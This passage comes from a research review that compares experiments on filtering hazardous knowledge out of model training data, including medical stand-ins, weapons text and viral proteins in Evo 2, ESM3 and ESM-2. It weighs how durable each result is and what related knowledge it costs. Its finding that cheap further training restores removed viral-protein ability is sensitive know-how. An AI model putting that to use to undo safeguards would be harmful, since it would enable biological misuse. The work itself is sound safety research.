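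The experiment also gives a reason not to judge a filter by how well it sorts documents. One of the most accurate classifiers on the researchers' examples made the results slightly worse when they added it to the filter for a real training collection. They suspect that their examples, which an AI model had written, did not resemble real documents closely enough. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the effect persisted after further training.

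*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) points out that dangerous and harmless knowledge can be hard to separate because they share words, concepts and causal explanations. A narrow filter may leave enough related science for the model to work out much of what is missing, while a broad one may remove knowledge that doctors and biologists need. The paper proposes keeping hazardous sentences in the training text and marking each one, so that the model learns what to refuse. But the model would still have the knowledge, so marking is a weaker protection for an open-weight model.

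Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to filter more precisely by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as the stand-in. With medical tokens removed, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents was equivalent to training with about one thirtieth of the computing. Filtering slightly worsened performance on biology, the most closely related subject, but not on more distant subjects.

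When Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, the token-filtered model refused about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more of the ordinary questions. For medicine, this contradicts some earlier work, which had suggested that a model must understand harmful material to refuse it. The filtered model may have learned to recognise a subject that had been removed from its training data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from relatively few documents, but not for general tendencies such as abusive language, which a model can learn from almost any part of its training data.

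### Leaving viruses out of biological models

Some models learn from biological sequences instead of ordinary writing. Evo 2, described in *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), learned from 9 trillion base pairs, the units of DNA. Its developers left out viruses that infect people, other animals, plants and fungi. The developers of ESM3-open, the open version of the protein model ESM3, left out viral sequences and sequences from agents on a US control list, according to *Protein Set Transformer*.

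Both models did worse on the excluded subject. *The time window before biological AI spreads* reports that Evo 2 became worse at modelling human viruses and making related predictions. ESM3-open became much worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins but lost little ability with other proteins. The size of Evo 2's loss is uncertain because nobody knows how well an unfiltered version would have done.

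In October 2026, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues addressed that problem in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* by training filtered and unfiltered models at each of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. All were based on ESM-2, an earlier protein model. Their filters ranged from removing only proteins of viruses that infect people to removing all viral proteins and their close relatives.

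Filtering out viral proteins reduced performance on them more in larger models, with almost no effect on other proteins. One test compared the predicted and measured rankings of mutations by their effects, with a score of 1 meaning perfect agreement. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the unfiltered models' scores on viral proteins rose by 0.196, while the scores of models trained without any viral proteins rose by 0.071, or 36% as much. On other proteins, the two groups improved almost equally, by 0.232 and 0.231.

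A single family of viruses accounted for most of the average loss, and on the mutation test it was the only family for which the researchers could be confident of any loss at the largest size. An assessor who saw only the average might wrongly assume that the filter worked equally well for every virus.

Further training on the excluded sequences restored almost all the lost performance in models of every size. The computing cost rose with model size, by about three to six times between the two largest models, but never exceeded about $80. That figure leaves out the work of finding suitable sequences. Maiwald and colleagues consider this omission reasonable because most of the sequences are public.

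For this kind of model, filtering therefore gives little lasting protection while the same data remains easy to get. This is a reason to consider controlling access to new data, and one finding supports doing so. Filtering mainly affected the removed families, so the models had not simply learned about them from other viruses. If that also holds for larger models, restricting a small amount of new data could have a real effect.

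### Training against a subject as well as removing it

In *DETER*, published in November, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make filtering last longer. They again used harmless medical text as a stand-in, and trained models with 113 million to about 1 billion parameters. They first removed the most heavily medical documents, which made up 20% of the training text. Then, at regular intervals during normal training on the remaining text, they used some of the removed documents to make the model worse at predicting medical text.

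They measured durability by how much additional medical text a model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

| Model size, in parameters | Tokens needed after filtering alone | Tokens needed after DETER | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.39 million | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 |
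| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 |

DETER's advantage grew with model size, while filtering alone became no more durable. Even with a twentyfold improvement, 2.09 million tokens is only 0.010% of the text in the largest model's original training, and Glarou and Jaggi describe the amounts as small. General knowledge declined little, but biology knowledge declined more, and at the largest size DETER reduced it somewhat more than filtering alone did.

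These figures are hard to compare with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* because O'Brien and colleagues tested whether much larger models could answer biology questions, while Glarou and Jaggi tested how well small models could predict medical writing. A model might learn the vocabulary and style of medical papers long before it learned the facts. In some of DETER's tests on medical questions, the difference between the methods did last longer than in text prediction.

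### Judging a result

The table compares the five experiments on the points that matter most to an assessor.

| Experiment | What the researchers left out | Largest model, in parameters | Tested with information supplied? | Loss in related harmless subjects | Did the effect last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biology papers, as a stand-in | 6.9 billion | Yes; scores nearly recovered | Little found, but virology not counted as harmless | Partly, up to the limit tested |
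| Chen and colleagues | Text about actual weapons | Not stated | No | None significant in biology and chemistry | Not tested |
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine, as a stand-in | 1.8 billion | No | Slight, in biology | Longer than a safeguard added after training |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | 3 billion | No | Almost none for other proteins | No |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine, as a stand-in | 1.03 billion | No | Some, in biology | Longer than filtering alone, but not long |

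The use of medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject matters because medicine is a huge subject, and removing a fifth of the training text is very different from removing a few thousand dangerous documents. Good results for medicine show that the method can work on a large, fairly distinct subject. Chen and colleagues removed actual weapons-related text and got a much more modest result, so the best figure from a harmless subject may not apply to a dangerous one.

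Assessors should also check which harmless knowledge the researchers tested. A filter for dangerous biology is unlikely to damage a model's knowledge of law, so a good average score across 57 subjects can hide a serious loss in one of them. The most informative test covers the harmless subject closest to the filtered material, with questions written by people who work in that subject.

The effect of model size is the hardest point to settle. Rathi and Radford found that filtering removed more ability from larger models, as did Maiwald and colleagues. But their largest models were far smaller than today's strongest systems, which may be much better at working out missing facts from related science. The evidence on durability is also mixed. The removed ability became harder to recover as the protein models grew, but not with filtering alone in DETER. A developer who plans to rely on filtering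 should train matched models at several sizes and check the trend before training the largest one.

None of the five experiments measured uplift, because no people took part. To find out how much a filter reduces uplift, researchers could randomly assign people to use the internet alone, the internet with a filtered model, or the internet with an unfiltered one. Suppose 5%, 13% and 15% of these groups, respectively, completed a harmless stand-in task. The unfiltered model's uplift would be ten percentage points and the filtered model's eight, so filtering would have removed only a fifth of the uplift, even if it had removed nearly all the knowledge that a written test could detect. If the filtered group's rate were 6% instead, filtering would have removed nine tenths of the uplift.
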